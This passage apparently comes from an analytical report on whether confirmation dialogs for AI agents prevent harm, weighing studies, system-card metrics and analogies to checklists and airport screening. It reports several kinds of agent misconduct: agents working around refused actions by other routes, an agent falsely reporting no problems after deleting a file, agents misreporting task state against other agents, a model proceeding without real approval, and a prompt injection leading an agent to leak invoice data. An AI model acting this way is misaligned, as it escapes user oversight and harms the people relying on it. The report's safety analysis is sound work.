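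In 31 of the 290 reports, the dialog left the command's effect unclear, a problem that more attention would not have solved. Of all 290 reports, 158 are confirmed incidents, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw that nobody had shown to cause harm.

A dialog usually shows a command, and the command often just names a file to run. For example, `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code is in `setup.py`, with the same access to the computer as the user. A user who approves the command approves all of that code after seeing only the file's name. The name doesn't reliably show what the code does, because the agent may have written the file a minute earlier, or an attacker may have changed it. If the user clicks "always allow", the approval can also cover every later version of the file.

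Opening the file first helps, but the file may run other files. The study gives the example of `cargo build`, the standard command for building a program in the language Rust. Programs usually include packages written by strangers, and a package can include a script that runs during the build. A malicious script could read the key the user needs to log in to servers. The dialog would show only `cargo build`, which the user may have approved hundreds of times, and the agent would be no more aware of the danger than the user.

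A user may also not know how the shell will interpret a command. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but the shell expands that character to the path of the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory. A user who knew about the file might well have approved the command, since it appeared to do what the agent intended.

Longer commands show more but can be harder to judge. In an example from the same study, a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file. The dialog displays a small program that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement and then searches for the result. One option is to approve the command and not be asked again about `sed -i`, which edits files in place and can rewrite any file the user is allowed to change. Someone could read the whole program, correctly judge it harmless, and then choose that option,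 granting far more access than the task needed.

Users may never find out which dialogs misled them. In 68% of the reports of damage or demonstrated attacks that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the reports that recorded whether they noticed, but in 8% the affected user never did. Those cases typically involved stolen passwords or keys, and they are known only because security researchers reported them. An attacker can also make a dialog display a different action from the one that runs, according to research cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

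### When every step looks acceptable

A dialog can describe an action accurately and still leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* illustrates this with a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains a prompt injection, which leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. If a dialog appeared at every step, the user would have a good reason to approve each one:

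| Action | Why it looks acceptable |
|---|---|
| Read the invoices | The task can't be done otherwise |
| Save `report.csv` | Nothing leaves the computer |
| Send `report.csv` to the auditor | The user approved this recipient and expects a report to go out |

Together, the requests give the auditor data that the user had said must not be sent, although no single request mentions sending it. The study calls this a cumulative violation. In a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, the request itself shows the violation.

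Paying closer attention to the last dialog would not help, because an agent that had followed the instruction and put only the totals into `report.csv` would show an identical request to send the file. A user who decides from the dialog alone cannot tell the two requests apart, so their sensitivity, in the sense used earlier for rare threats, is zero. They can refuse the harmful request only by refusing the harmless one too.

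In this example, the user could still open the attachment and see the raw rows. That works when the forbidden data is easy to recognise and the user has time to look. It works less well when the agent shares access first and adds the sensitive data later. Suppose an agent asks to share a folder with a contractor, and the folder contains only drawings. Twenty steps later, it asks to save a salary list there. The user could open the list and find nothing wrong with it. To notice the problem, they would have to remember who can see the folder.

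The researchers also measured how much of the evidence lies outside the final action. They built an automatic monitor that records where each file's contents came from and compares each new action with the user's restrictions. It caught 69 of 80 staged cumulative violations, but only 16 without its record of the combined effect of earlier steps. The user of an ordinary dialog also lacks this record, though they may remember some of the earlier steps. Some experimental dialogs therefore describe the combined effect of the steps so far.

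The full monitor caught 38 of 40 local violations, a slightly higher rate than for cumulative ones, so cumulative violations were harder to catch even with a complete history. When parts of that history were missing, it caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. Those 80 were variants of 16 scripted attacks, so these counts are less precise than counts from 80 independent cases would be. The drop from 69 to 16 is still hard to explain by chance.

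### When the agent finds another way

Agents are built to try another method when one fails. This helps when a website is down, but it can also lead them to look for another way to do something the user has just refused. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner concluded that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do".

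The researchers point out that the agent may have found an acceptable alternative. The practitioner had no way to tell, partly because a refusal is ambiguous. Someone who denies a request to open a password file may object only to opening that file, or may not want the agent to do anything that requires the password. Ordinary dialogs record only that the user denied one action. An agent that finds the same password elsewhere has complied with the recorded refusal while doing what the user was trying to prevent.

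Some of the 290 reports show how little a refusal may cover. In 77 of them, the rules for the agent's built-in file tools didn't apply to its shell commands, so an agent that couldn't read a protected file with the built-in tool could print the file with a shell command. Filters on shell commands contributed to 52 reports, some of which may also be among the 77. A filter that blocks the usual command for deleting files doesn't stop a short Python program from deleting them, because the filter checks a command's wording and not its effect.

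Persistence makes small gaps in coverage much more serious. Suppose that an attentive user refuses every harmful action that a dialog accurately describes. The user then blocks any one route with probability a × f, the chance that a dialog appears and shows the real effect. If the agent tries m routes to the same harmful result, the user has to block all of them:

share of harm stopped = (a × f)^m

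With the earlier illustrative values of a = 0.95 and f = 0.8, the user stops 76% of the harm if the agent tries one route, 58% if it tries two and 44% if it tries three. This assumes the routes are equally well covered and independent. Real agents often give up or choose a harmless alternative, and a user who has just refused one request may look harder at the next. But the routes an agent tries last may be the unusual ones that nobody wrote a rule for.

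Even if every forbidden action is blocked, an agent can still do harm with permitted ones. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studied several agents that shared computer systems and competed over resources. Each agent was told which resources were its responsibility, but its technical permissions also let it act on the other agents' resources. Adding software that enforced the boundaries stopped agents from crossing them. It also prevented most of the harm, at least when an agent could succeed at its task without crossing one. The remaining harm came from agents that misreported the state of their own tasks to put another agent at a disadvantage. The software did not block these reports because each agent was authorized to report on its own task.

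### How often agents exceed their authority

Users state many of their limits in ordinary language, so an agent has to respect limits that no software enforces. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped and expanded them into 286 tasks. They ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of the runs, the agent did something it had no authority to do.

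For each task, the researchers wrote down the user's instruction, what counted as finishing, and one or more actions the user had not authorised. A run counted towards the 19.2% if the agent took at least one of those actions, whether or not it finished the task or caused damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account has overstepped, even if it then reports the right fix. Another model judged the runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on overstepping.

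The figure therefore measures overreach, not harm. In 36.6% of the cases of overreach, the forbidden action would cause no direct safety or privacy harm. Agents took an unauthorised action of a directly harmful kind in about 12% of all runs. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped about as often when the action was harmful (17.9%) as when it wasn't (20.8%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

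The 19.2% figure also doesn't measure how often agents overstep in everyday use. The researchers started from cases where agents had already gone wrong, and they deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. Both choices would make the rate higher than in a typical session. But they counted only the actions on their lists, so they missed any other overreach, and the tasks were shorter than much of the work people now give agents.

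The rate of overreach varied from 10.5% to 26.6% between combinations of model, reasoning effort and software. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% against 19.3%). In another set of matched pairs, ordinary pressures led to more overreach than malicious instructions (23.5% against 17.6%). Defences against prompt injection would not prevent the overreach caused by ordinary pressures. Users would also struggle to spot overreach from the results, because 1,209 of the 6,327 runs that finished the task included it.

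Zhang and colleagues let agents contact a simulated user, who answered questions and refused any unauthorised action they proposed. Agents contacted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. The researchers found overreach in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others, and the difference remained after they adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and subject area. Asking may have kept some agents within their limits, but the researchers didn't assign agents to ask or not to ask, and agents that ask may be more careful in other ways too.

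The 14.0% can't all be agents working around a refusal. An agent may have asked about something else, or overstepped before it asked. Runs with both a question and overreach made up about 4.5% of all runs (0.318 × 0.14), which is a rough upper limit on how often agents worked around a refusal. That is less than a quarter of the runs with overreach. In the rest, the agent overstepped without consulting the user before it finished, so there was no refusal to work around.

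## Do companies' safety claims measure harm prevented?

Companies that make AI agents publish many of their safety tests in system cards, documents that accompany a new model or product. For confirmation dialogs, they usually report confirmation recall, the share of actions needing confirmation for which the agent asked. Recall is close to *a* in the formula for the share of harm stopped. It measures how often users get a chance to refuse, but not how much harm their refusals prevent.

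### What OpenAI measured for Operator

When OpenAI ran Operator on 100 tasks without safeguards, it found 13 errors. Users could have undone eight of them within a few minutes. The five more serious errors were a misaddressed email, a wrongly dated medication reminder, a wrong item in a food order and two bulk removals of email labels. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of these more serious errors could be from about 2% to 11%.

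OpenAI measured recall on a separate set of 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. With its safeguards in place, the model requested confirmation 92% of the time.

The card also contains a claim about harm. OpenAI wrote that it had reduced the risk from model mistakes by approximately 90%, primarily through confirmations. It didn't explain how it calculated this figure or mention repeating the 100 tasks with people answering the dialogs. The 90% is close to the recall of 92%, so OpenAI may have assumed that users would catch almost every mistake they were asked about. If confirmations alone are to stop 90% of the harm, and a dialog appears 92% of the time, the other three links must together reach:

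f × d × h = 0.90 / 0.92 = 0.98

The denial rate *d* would then have to be at least 98%, and none of the experiments described earlier found a rate near that. At the 60% denial rate from Yan's overreach experiment, a recall of 92% would mean stopping at most 55% of the harm. At the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, it would mean stopping at most 12.5%.

Users may be better at catching Operator's mistakes than at judging shell commands, because they know, for example, who should receive an email. Operator also refused some risky tasks and had a watch mode, both of which may account for part of the 90%. The claim could therefore be closer to the truth than these calculations suggest, but the card's only evidence for it is how often the agent asked for confirmation.

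### Recall in later models

In an addendum on a newer version of Operator, built on the model o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that the confirmation rate had risen from 92% to 94%. The agent now asked before every financial transaction in the test. Two months later, OpenAI published these results for ChatGPT agent:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | First Operator | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation recall, all relevant actions | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
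| Recall before changing permissions, for example on a shared document | 100.0% | – | – |
| Recall before high-stakes communications | 99.9% | – | – |
| Recall before financial transactions | 100.0% | – | – |
| Tasks in which it did not share sensitive data by mistake | 8 of 8 | – | – |

OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. Both versions of Operator scored one or two points lower here than in their own cards. Either the test had changed or its results vary from run to run, so differences of this size between models mean little. The eight tests of data sharing are also too few to rule out a serious problem, because an agent that wrongly shared data in 31% of such tasks would pass all eight about one time in 20.

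The scores had barely changed a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers seven models, from GPT-5.2 to the three versions of GPT-5.6, which scored 0.91 to 0.94 for confirmations in general and 0.98 to 1.00 for both financial transactions and high-stakes communications. If these scores are shares of actions, as in the earlier cards, a score of 0.98 means that about one transaction in 50 went ahead without a dialog. OpenAI now puts the rules about when to ask in the instructions the model receives with each session, which lets the company update them quickly but still relies on the model to follow them.

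### What recall leaves out

Recall is a substitute for harm prevented, which is harder to measure. A substitute is useful if improving it reliably improves the outcome people care about. If users behaved like Anthropic's testers, raising recall from 92% to 100% would raise the harm stopped from 12.5% to 13.6% at most. An agent that asked before every action would have perfect recall, but those users would still let more than 86% of the dangerous actions through.

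Higher recall can increase harm, because users who see more dialogs may read them less carefully. In this example, the gain disappears if the denial rate falls from 13.6% to 12.5%. Such a decline wouldn't show up in the published scores, because no users took part in the tests.

Recall also doesn't account for unnecessary dialogs. To measure those, a company would have to publish precision too (the share of dialogs that are for actions needing confirmation). OpenAI's confirmation results for Operator, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.6 don't include precision. Without it, readers can't distinguish an agent that asks at the right moments from one that asks all the time.

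An agent can also ask for permission and then go ahead without it, and a test that measures only recall would still count the request as a success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to be open by accident. Astra often tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its written reasoning identified the messages as automated. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently in real use.

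Another substitute for harm prevented is the number of actions a safeguard blocks. Anthropic reports that automated review blocked something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, and calls this evidence that the feature is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But a reviewer that blocked only harmless commands in one session out of ten would produce the same figure.

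### A test that counts outcomes

OpenAI came closer to measuring harm in another test of GPT-6 Astra. It had models work in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, sales and project management. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI counted how often a model caused an outcome such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions about when to get the user's approval. These are some of the results:

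| Outcome | Confirmation policy | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | no | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| | yes | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | no | 33.5% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| | yes | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | no | 15.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| | yes | 8.5% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 4.5% |

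The policy reduced misaligned outcomes by 57% to 63% for the three older models, but by only 12% for Astra, whose data leaks did not decrease. Astra without the policy did better than any of the older models with it. In this test, using a better model prevented more harm than adding instructions to ask, and left less harm for those instructions to prevent.

It isn't clear how much of this protection real users would get. OpenAI changed the model's instructions and doesn't say who, if anyone, answered the model's requests for approval. If a task counted as safe whenever the agent stopped to ask, the results hold only if users refuse every harmful request. If the whole 10.8-point reduction for GPT-5.6 Sol came from such requests, the rate of misaligned outcomes would fall from 18.8% to 12.3% with users who deny 60% of them, and only to 17.3% with users who deny 13.6%.

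These tasks were meant to trip the models up, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. For a more typical sample, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work with Codex, had each model continue the conversations with simulated tools, and used a monitoring model to grade the models' actions. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, defined as something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, in 73 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol (about one in 740) and 34 for Astra (about one in 1,600).

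In one of the flagged cases, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the results. Astra let the helper take every available action in the connected services and turned off approval for individual actions. The user would then see no confirmation dialogs from the helper, even if Astra scored well on recall for its own actions.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly less likely to perform misaligned and potentially destructive actions" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The workplace tests support this for misaligned outcomes overall. For destructive actions, the models differed only without the confirmation policy, when Astra scored 0.0% and Sol scored 2.9%. With the policy, which users get by default, both scored 0.0%.

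### How many developers publish safety results

Most agents have much less published evidence than OpenAI's. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the first public database of deployed agents, found that developers generally gave ample information about what their agents could do but limited information about safety and risk management.

The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), examines 30 widely used agents in more depth. Developers had disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of them, and only four agents had their own system card. A card for the underlying model is not a substitute, because the same model may run in one product that requires confirmation before every command and in another that never does.

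The Index records whether safety results exist but doesn't assess whether they measure harm. Its entry for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent lists tests for jailbreaks, invented facts, bias, prompt injection and dangerous biological knowledge, among others. The entry also says that some actions, such as checking out a shopping cart, need the user's approval, but it doesn't list the recall results. At most five of the 30 agents in the Index had any internal safety results, so even fewer may have had evidence that their dialogs prevent harm.

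The same entry lists "None found" under known incidents. This is weak evidence of safety, because users may never notice a leaked password. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for publishing individual cases of misbehaviour, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports can show what went wrong and how, but not how often, because a list of cases has no denominator.

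### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

The closest thing to a measure of harm in real use is a comparison of Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review and had a model grade them on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm, where 0 was something easily reversed, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 was damage like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

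Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested and concluded that automated review leads to fewer harmful actions.

Unlike recall, this comparison concerns damage in people's actual work. But Anthropic published rates only for flagged sessions, and the overall rate also depends on how many sessions its systems flag:

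harmful flagged sessions / all sessions = share flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm

If the systems flag 100 per 100,000 sessions with manual approval and 263 per 100,000 with automated review, both groups have about 6.3 harmful flagged sessions per 100,000, and automated review has made no difference to the rate of harm. This could happen if blocking an action often causes the systems to flag the session, because the automated group would then include many flagged sessions where the danger never led to harm. If the systems instead flag fewer sessions with automated review than with manual approval, the true advantage of automated review is larger than the published rates suggest.

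Anthropic did not publish how many sessions its systems flagged in each group, so nobody outside the company can tell which is the case. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis, so companies with strict data rules are probably underrepresented.

Grading by a model adds another uncertainty, and Anthropic reports no check of the grades against human judgement. Random errors would affect both groups, but some errors could favour automated review. The reviewing model sometimes lets overreach through because it misclassifies an action as one the user agreed to. If the grading model makes the same mistake about the same action, it classes the harm as requested and leaves it out of the 2.4%. This error would affect manual sessions less, because no reviewing model filtered their actions.

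Users had also chosen their own mode, since automated review did not become the default until August. Those who chose it may have been more experienced or worked on less sensitive systems. But automated review also lets the agent work longer without stopping, so a session may contain more actions that could go wrong, which would make automated review look worse than it is. Self-selection also affects Anthropic's finding that business customers who adopted automated review submit about 25% more code changes, since those customers may already have been more productive.

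The manual group doesn't show the effect of dialogs alone, either. Many users have rules that let commands run without a dialog, and those rules apply in manual sessions, so some of the harm in the manual group may come from commands that nobody had to approve. Automated review sets aside the broadest of these rules, such as one that allows any Python program. For a company choosing a default, manual approval as people really use it is a sensible comparison. But every group had dialogs or review, so the data can't show whether dialogs prevented any harm.

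### What happened with surgical checklists

Medical researchers have had similar trouble establishing whether a visible safeguard works. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied a 19-item checklist that surgical teams go through aloud. Before the first cut, for example, they check the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The researchers followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

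Many hospitals then adopted the checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each introduced it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. With more than 100,000 operations in each period, the study would easily have detected an improvement as large as the earlier one.

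Both results could be right. The eight hospitals in the first study had help introducing the checklist and knew that researchers were watching. Their teams carried out all six basic safety steps for 57% of patients, up from 34%, so the checklist, or the attention that came with it, changed what they did. In Ontario, the government required hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it in nearly all operations, but a team can complete the form without having the conversation it is supposed to prompt.

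Like confirmation recall, the Ontario usage figures show only that a safeguard appeared, not whether anyone paid attention to it. A dialog could likewise work well for trained staff who know someone is watching, but do little when a company turns it on for everyone.

Neither study assigned the checklist at random. Other improvements at the eight hospitals could have contributed to the first result, and changes in Ontario could have hidden a small benefit in the second.

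### A fair test of a dialog

A company could measure what a dialog prevents by randomly assigning users to three versions of the same agent: one with no dialog, one that shows a dialog before risky actions, and one with automated review that blocks those actions. The version without a dialog is essential because agents avoid some dangers on their own. The company should randomize by user rather than by session, because someone who gets used to clicking "allow" in one session will bring the habit to the next.

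Real disasters are too rare to wait for, so the researchers would plant dangers in the users' work. They might hide a prompt injection in a web page or give the agent access to a shared folder that looks like a temporary one. The dangers would have to be rare, perhaps one in several hundred actions, because people respond differently when threats are common. They would also have to appear at random points in long sessions, so the researchers could measure how attention changes over time.

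The main outcome would be whether the harmful action ran, not which button the user pressed. Users could work on copies of their own projects, with fake passwords and no connection to live systems, so the agent could act without doing real damage. A script could then check whether the file was gone or the password had reached an outside server. This check would cover all four links, including cases where an agent finds another route after a refusal. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, by contrast, the dangerous command appeared only as text in the dialog.

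The researchers would also need to count false alarms, the time users spend and the tasks they finish. Otherwise a reviewer that blocks everything would score best. OpenAI deals with a similar problem in its test of whether models overwrite a user's changes to files, since a model that did nothing would never overwrite them. It also measures how often a model both preserves the changes and completes the task correctly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol preserved the changes in 83% of cases but did both in only 44%.

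Some users will switch the dialogs off. The researchers should let them, and still count them in the dialog group. Leaving them out would compare the more patient users of one version with all the users of the other, and moving them to the group without dialogs would bring back the problem of people choosing their own mode. If a quarter of users switch the dialogs off, the measured benefit will be about three quarters of what it would have been, which is the benefit the product provides in practice.

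Users should also be free to choose which tasks and accounts they give the agent. The researchers could then see whether people who get confirmation dialogs delegate riskier work, which would offset part of the dialogs' benefit.

### How many sessions the test needs

The number of sessions depends on how common the harm is and how large a difference the researchers want to detect. If harm occurs in a share p₁ of sessions with one version and p₂ with another, each group needs about:

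n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which means that the test will report a difference one time in 20 when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For the rates in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions:

n = 7.85 × (0.0590 + 0.0234) / 0.039² ≈ 425

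Measuring rare harm takes far more sessions, as the table shows. The third row assumes that the agent carries out a planted dangerous action in 80% of sessions without a dialog, and that a dialog stops 9% of that harm, as in the earlier example with Anthropic's testers.

| Difference to detect | Sessions per group |
|---|---|
| 6.3% against 2.4% (serious harm in flagged sessions) | 425 |
| 0.135% against 0.063% (serious flags in OpenAI's simulated Codex tasks) | 30,000 |
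| 80% against 72.8% (planted dangers) | 540 |
| 1 in 10,000 against 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 |

If accidents occur naturally in one of every 10,000 sessions, a company would need almost a million sessions to show that a dialog halves them. Planting one danger in each session reduces that to a few hundred, even for a dialog that does very little. More sessions would not fix a biased comparison, though. Anthropic may have had far more than 425 flagged sessions in each group, but that would not answer the questions about how it selected and graded them.

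The real test would have to be somewhat larger than the formula suggests. Comparing three groups with each other calls for a stricter significance level, which adds about a third. If a quarter of users switch the dialogs off, the difference shrinks and the 540 sessions become about 940. Sessions by the same person also resemble each other, so they carry less information than sessions by different people. With *m* sessions per user and a correlation ρ between them, the researchers have to multiply the total by:

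1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For 20 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9. With all three adjustments, each group needs about 3,600 sessions, or roughly 180 users, so the three groups need about 540 users in total. Anthropic's experiment had almost twice as many testers, but each took part in only one session.

OpenAI could have checked its claim about Operator with even less effort. A 90% reduction would have lowered the error rate from 13% to 1.3%, and about 70 tasks per group are enough to detect that difference. Detecting the same reduction in the five more serious errors would take about 200 tasks per group. Repeating the original 100 tasks with ordinary users answering the dialogs would have been a reasonable start.

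## Is a confirmation dialog security theatre, and whom does it serve?

Few companies have published evidence that their confirmation dialogs prevent harm. A dialog can still benefit a company because it calms users and leaves a record that they agreed. Critics use the term "security theatre" for measures that merely reassure people, but Bruce Schneier, the security expert who coined it, has defended some of these measures.

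### What Schneier meant by security theatre

*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines security theatre by the designer's purpose, as "security primarily designed to make you feel more secure". A later Schneier essay, quoted in Mother Jones, describes it by its effect, as measures that reassure people "without doing anything to actually improve their security". *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (Glaskowsky, 2008) allows for a small benefit, referring to measures that don't significantly improve security.

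A confirmation dialog's effect is a better test of whether it is security theatre than the motive for adding it. An engineer may add a dialog in good faith and be wrong about how users will answer it. The effect is also easier for outsiders to check, because they can measure how often users deny requests but can't measure motive.

Schneier's 2007 essay began with a visit to a maternity ward, where every baby wore an electronic tag that set off an alarm if the baby was carried out. About 233 infants had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or about 1 in 375,000 births. Schneier thought the tags mainly reassured mothers, and he approved because their fear was much greater than the danger. He said the same of tamper-resistant medicine packaging. A poisoner can get through the seal with a syringe, but the packaging brought people's fear of poisoning closer to the real risk, which was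 minimal.

Schneier considers security theatre useful when people feel less safe than they are, but he thinks it more often does harm by making them feel safer than they are.

A dialog could be useful theatre for someone who is afraid to let an agent read public web pages, even though the agent has no access to their accounts. But most of the evidence suggests that people who already use agents are not afraid enough. Many approve actions without close review or have turned off some dialogs. Reassurance can also outlast the conditions that justified it. Someone who relaxed when an agent could only draft emails may stay relaxed after an update lets it send them.

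Schneier (2008) argues in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* that people don't correct such errors when they have seen too few good and bad outcomes to draw a conclusion, or are too emotional about the subject. People can soon tell from crime rates whether a new burglar alarm works. But if a country had no terrorist attacks before or after it adopted a security system, nobody can tell whether the system did anything.

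A single user is in a similar position with an agent. If one dialog in 10,000 concerns a dangerous action, a user who answers 40 dialogs a day will see a dangerous one about every 250 days, and may not recognise it. The agent's maker sees far more sessions and could find out how often the dialog works.

### The airport tests

Airport screening in the United States is the standard example of security theatre. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, ABC News, 2015) reported that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests. In one test, an investigator set off a metal detector, but the screeners who searched him by hand missed the fake bomb taped to his back. A measure like confirmation recall would count that test as a success because the alarm went off.

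The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, publishes how many guns it finds. Schneier (2015), in *Why are We Spending $7 Billion on TSA?*, points out that nobody can tell from the 2,212 it found in 2014 how many it missed. A 95% failure rate would suggest it missed more than 40,000, but a gun a passenger has forgotten in a bag is easier to find than one somebody has hidden.

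In 2013, the head of the TSA excused earlier failures by telling Congress that the testers were like "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the screeners would do. That excuse was harder to use in 2015, when John Roth, the inspector general responsible for the new tests, told the Senate that auditors without special training had carried them out at eight airports, with consistent results (Roth, 2015, *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*). The exact results are secret, so the figure of 67 out of 70 comes from officials who spoke to ABC News.

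Techdirt's *TSA* quotes another objection from the TSA, that the tests covered only "a discrete segment" of its defences. Roth had already rejected this argument. The tests covered the checkpoint as a whole, and the auditors found "layers of security simply missing".

Undercover tests can't measure how many people never try to bring a bomb because they expect screeners to find it. *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (Schneier, 2015) repeats an argument Schneier first made in 2008, that screeners only have to be good enough. Police will probably arrest anyone caught with a bomb, so no terrorist will plan a plot that depends on getting one through the checkpoint if there is a decent chance of getting caught.

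A simple model shows how much the failure rate matters. Let q be the chance of getting caught, G what the attacker gains from success and L what the attacker loses if caught. The attempt isn't worthwhile when:

q × L > (1 − q) × G

or, equivalently, L / G > (1 − q) / q

Screeners who catch 80% of weapons deter everyone for whom getting caught is more than a quarter as bad as success is good, while screeners who catch 5% deter only people for whom getting caught is more than 19 times as bad as success is good. Schneier reaches a similar conclusion without this calculation. He considers a 20% failure rate acceptable and a 95% rate far too high.

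Confirmation dialogs deter very little. Nobody can deter an agent from an honest mistake. An attacker who hides a prompt injection in a web page loses almost nothing when a user clicks "deny", and the same page can mislead the next user's agent, so the attack is worth trying even if it is likely to fail. The attacker would lose more if a refusal led someone to remove the page, but a user who clicks "deny" may not realise there was an attack. A dialog with a low denial rate therefore doesn't have the large hidden deterrent effect that airport screening might have.

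### When a dialog is theatre

Schneier's account and the airport tests suggest four questions to ask about a dialog:

- Does it change which actions run, compared with the same agent without it?
- Has its maker checked?
- Do users believe it stops more than it does?
- Does it take the place of a safeguard that would stop more?

A dialog is theatre if it changes little but users think it does a lot. An untested dialog may still work, but its maker has no good reason to advertise it as protection. The TSA was in this position with its baggage scanners. In 2014, Roth's office found that the agency couldn't independently assess whether the scanners were detecting explosives as well as they should, and that more than $550 million of spending since 2009 had brought no improvement.

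A safeguard that displaces a better one does harm even if it fools nobody. Schneier wanted to spend less on checkpoints and more on intelligence and investigation, which work no matter what terrorists choose to attack.

Anthropic tested a programming agent that shows a dialog for every command. Its testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so the dialog changed little. Nobody seems to have asked users what share of dangerous commands they expect to catch, but participants in other oversight studies were overconfident, which suggests that users would guess too high.

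Whether the dialog displaces a better safeguard depends on the product. Automated review missed about an eighth as many of the same commands as dialogs did, so a company that could use it but relies on dialogs instead gives up a lot of protection. If the agent also runs in a sandbox, the dialog is an extra layer and may not displace anything.

A dialog for every command is security theatre for most users when it is the main safeguard. It can still protect a developer who reads each command before it runs on a live database.

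A dialog before a payment is more likely to reduce harm. It appears rarely, and the amount and recipient fit on one line, so the user can compare them with what they meant to buy. In OpenAI's tests, agents almost always asked before paying. There is good reason to expect the dialog to work, but no direct proof, because the company hasn't published how often users refuse a wrong payment.

Users are also less likely to overrate a payment dialog, because its purpose is narrow. It doesn't show that a shop is honest. A product can have both a payment dialog and a spending limit. On the current evidence, the dialog is a promising safeguard, but nobody has properly tested it.

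### What else the dialog does

Schneier noticed that the tags on newborn babies also protected the hospital. If someone abducted a baby, statistics about how rarely this happens would be a poor defence before a jury that had heard from a weeping mother, but the hospital could point to the tags to show that it had done something to prevent abductions. An agent's maker could similarly use a log of approvals to show that the user agreed to a deletion.

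Such a log is weaker evidence than it looks, because it proves only that somebody clicked. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at a network equipment company argues that approval can become a ritual, and that a record of an agent's actions reveals almost nothing about why it took them. The executive's company sells to businesses that run such agents, but the point holds for any approval that takes a user half a second.

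Human approval also makes AI easier to accept. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes it as the default safeguard in American proposals for AI in government, and calls the reasoning behind it "politically reassuring". A company's security department may also approve an agent more readily if staff must confirm its actions. This does harm only if the agent should have been rejected, because the dialog has then helped bring a dangerous product into use.

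### Who gets the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people get blamed for failures of automated systems that they only partly controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and it refers to the way blame falls on the nearest human operator, which protects the technology.

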